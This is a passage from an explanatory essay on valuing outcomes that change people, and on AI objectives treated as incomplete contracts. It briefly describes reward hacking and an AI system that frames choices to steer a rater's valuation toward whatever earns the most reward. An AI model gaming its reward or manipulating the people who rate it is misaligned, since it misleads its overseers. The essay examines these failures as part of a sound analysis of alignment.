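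### Experiences that change the person who values them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we cannot forecast some outcomes at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have already become vampires, and they say it is the best thing that ever happened to them.

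Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have imagined beforehand and also changes them as people, including what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives tasting a durian fruit as a small example of the first condition. You can't work out how much you would enjoy being a vampire, because you have no idea what it is like. Friends who have become vampires know, but they are judging as vampires. In Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), one of them admits he was unsure at first. His enthusiasm might mean that he has discovered something good, or only that vampires like being vampires.

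The direction of the change can also be uncertain. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) mentions that some people may come out of a war much kinder and others much more callous. A person deciding whether to enlist therefore can't know whether they will judge the result as a kinder person or a more callous one.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat the value of an experience as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance that being a vampire would be worth 20 to you and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Its expected value is $0.6\times 20-0.4\times 10=8$, which you can compare with the value of staying human. You need some evidence about how such changes turn out, such as other people's reports, but you don't have to imagine the experience. The resulting estimate is essentially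 the forecast that the irrelevance theorem requires.

The reply works well for the durian, where the person who tastes the fruit has much the same values as before. It works less well for the vampire, because the figures of 20 and −10 have to be on the same scale as the value of staying human. Those figures come from a vampire's preferences, while the value of staying human comes from a human's, and the reports provide no way to convert between them. Paul suggests choosing on a different basis, by asking whether you want to find out what the new life would be like and who you would become. Answering that question is more like assigning a value to the unknown, as Karni and Vierø do, than like making a forecast.

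Ana only hears about the language from a distance. It could transform the children who learn it, perhaps gradually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love changing people. If the children say at twenty that they are glad they learned it, their parents will have the same difficulty as the vampire's friends.

### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

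In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the objectives people give to AI systems with incomplete contracts. In their comparison, the developer is the employer, the AI system is the employee, and the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training, is the contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract would need the right score for every possible response to every possible input. Nobody can write one, because there are too many cases to list and human values are hard to turn into scores.

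The comparison helps explain reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Economists have long known that employees paid for what their employer can measure tend to neglect the rest of the job, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies that result to AI.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus mainly on what fills the gaps in contracts between people. A worker told to carry boxes across a room as fast as possible will walk around a vase even if nobody mentioned it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. The two propose that researchers try to build AI systems that fill gaps in a similar way. Their work doesn't provide a procedure like Maskin's, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes it as mostly a conceptual framework. Custom may not help much with unprecedented outcomes either.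 For example, no custom covers inventing a language for other people's children.

A developer could instead try Maskin's approach, defining the objective by what outcomes are worth to people without describing the outcomes, but his procedure depends on two parties who know each other's payoffs and have money to lose. An AI system that predicts people well might play the seller's part, offering choices that reveal what a person values. But if the person's valuation depends on how it is elicited, the system could also pick the choices that produce whichever valuation earns it the highest reward. For example, it might get a high rating from Ana by showing her the language beside a dull radio station, or a low one by showing it beside a much-loved local dialect.

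### Forecasting a payoff and judging an outcome

In Maskin's model, the parties have to forecast what a good could be worth to them before it exists and judge what it is worth once it does. Training on human ratings removes the need for people to make the forecast. Nobody has to say in advance how good an unwritten poem would be, because the AI system writes the poem and a rater reads and rates it.

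The rater still has to judge the poem, and the problem in the contract example can arise there. Suppose people's answers imply a value of 10 for a new product when they make comparisons, but 6 when they give separate scores. One developer trains a reward model on the comparisons and another trains one on the scores. Each model could predict its own raters' answers perfectly. If the product costs 8 to make, an AI system using the first model would recommend making it, while a system using the second would advise against it. Collecting more ratings of each kind would only increase each system's confidence in its recommendation.

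Ratings can also require forecasting. People can read a whole poem before rating it, but when they rate a plan for a new language, they have only a description and must imagine speaking the language at family dinners for twenty years. The developer could let one town try the language and then ask residents to rate it. Those ratings would be based on experience rather than a forecast, but the trial would take years, and the language would have changed some of the raters.

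### When less than a payoff is enough

An AI system doesn't always need an exact value for each outcome. To pick which of several draft replies to send, it only needs a ranking, provided the same reply comes first under every reasonable way of asking which is best.

A preference order is no longer enough when the system has to take risks. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, and the system must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, the gamble is worth 5 and the system should choose B. If B is worth only 4, the system should take the gamble, even though the order is the same. The system also needs more than an order when one outcome costs more to produce than another, as in the contract.

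A range will do if every value in it leads to the same decision. Let $f(x,m)$ again be the answer about $x$ under method $m$, now in the same units as the cost $c$, and consider only methods that nobody has good reason to reject. Then

$$\min_m f(x,m)>c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{go ahead}$$

$$\max_m f(x,m)<c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{don't}$$

The buyer's answers run from 6 to 10. Trade would be efficient by either method if the good cost 5 to supply, and by neither if it cost 12. The method matters only when the cost is between 6 and 10. Kreps's idea is useful in such cases, because a reversible choice lets people put off the valuation. Ana's school board, for example, could teach the language to one class for a term. A trial like this wouldn't help with an outcome that nobody can undo, or one that changes the people who would have to decide whether to undo it.

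Agreement about the worst outcomes can be enough to set limits. The twelve people who couldn't agree on a fine all thought that poisoning a river was far worse than the language or the dull songs. A developer could forbid an AI system to poison rivers without knowing how many dollars a river is worth. The system would still need another way to choose among permitted actions, and a list of forbidden acts would leave out disasters nobody had thought of.

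Such a rule is also harder to apply when the danger is only a possibility. Almost any chemical plant has some tiny chance of poisoning a river, so a system that refused every such risk could never help run one. To decide how small the chance must be, people have to weigh the river against what the plant produces, and the twelve never agreed on how much worse a poisoned river was.
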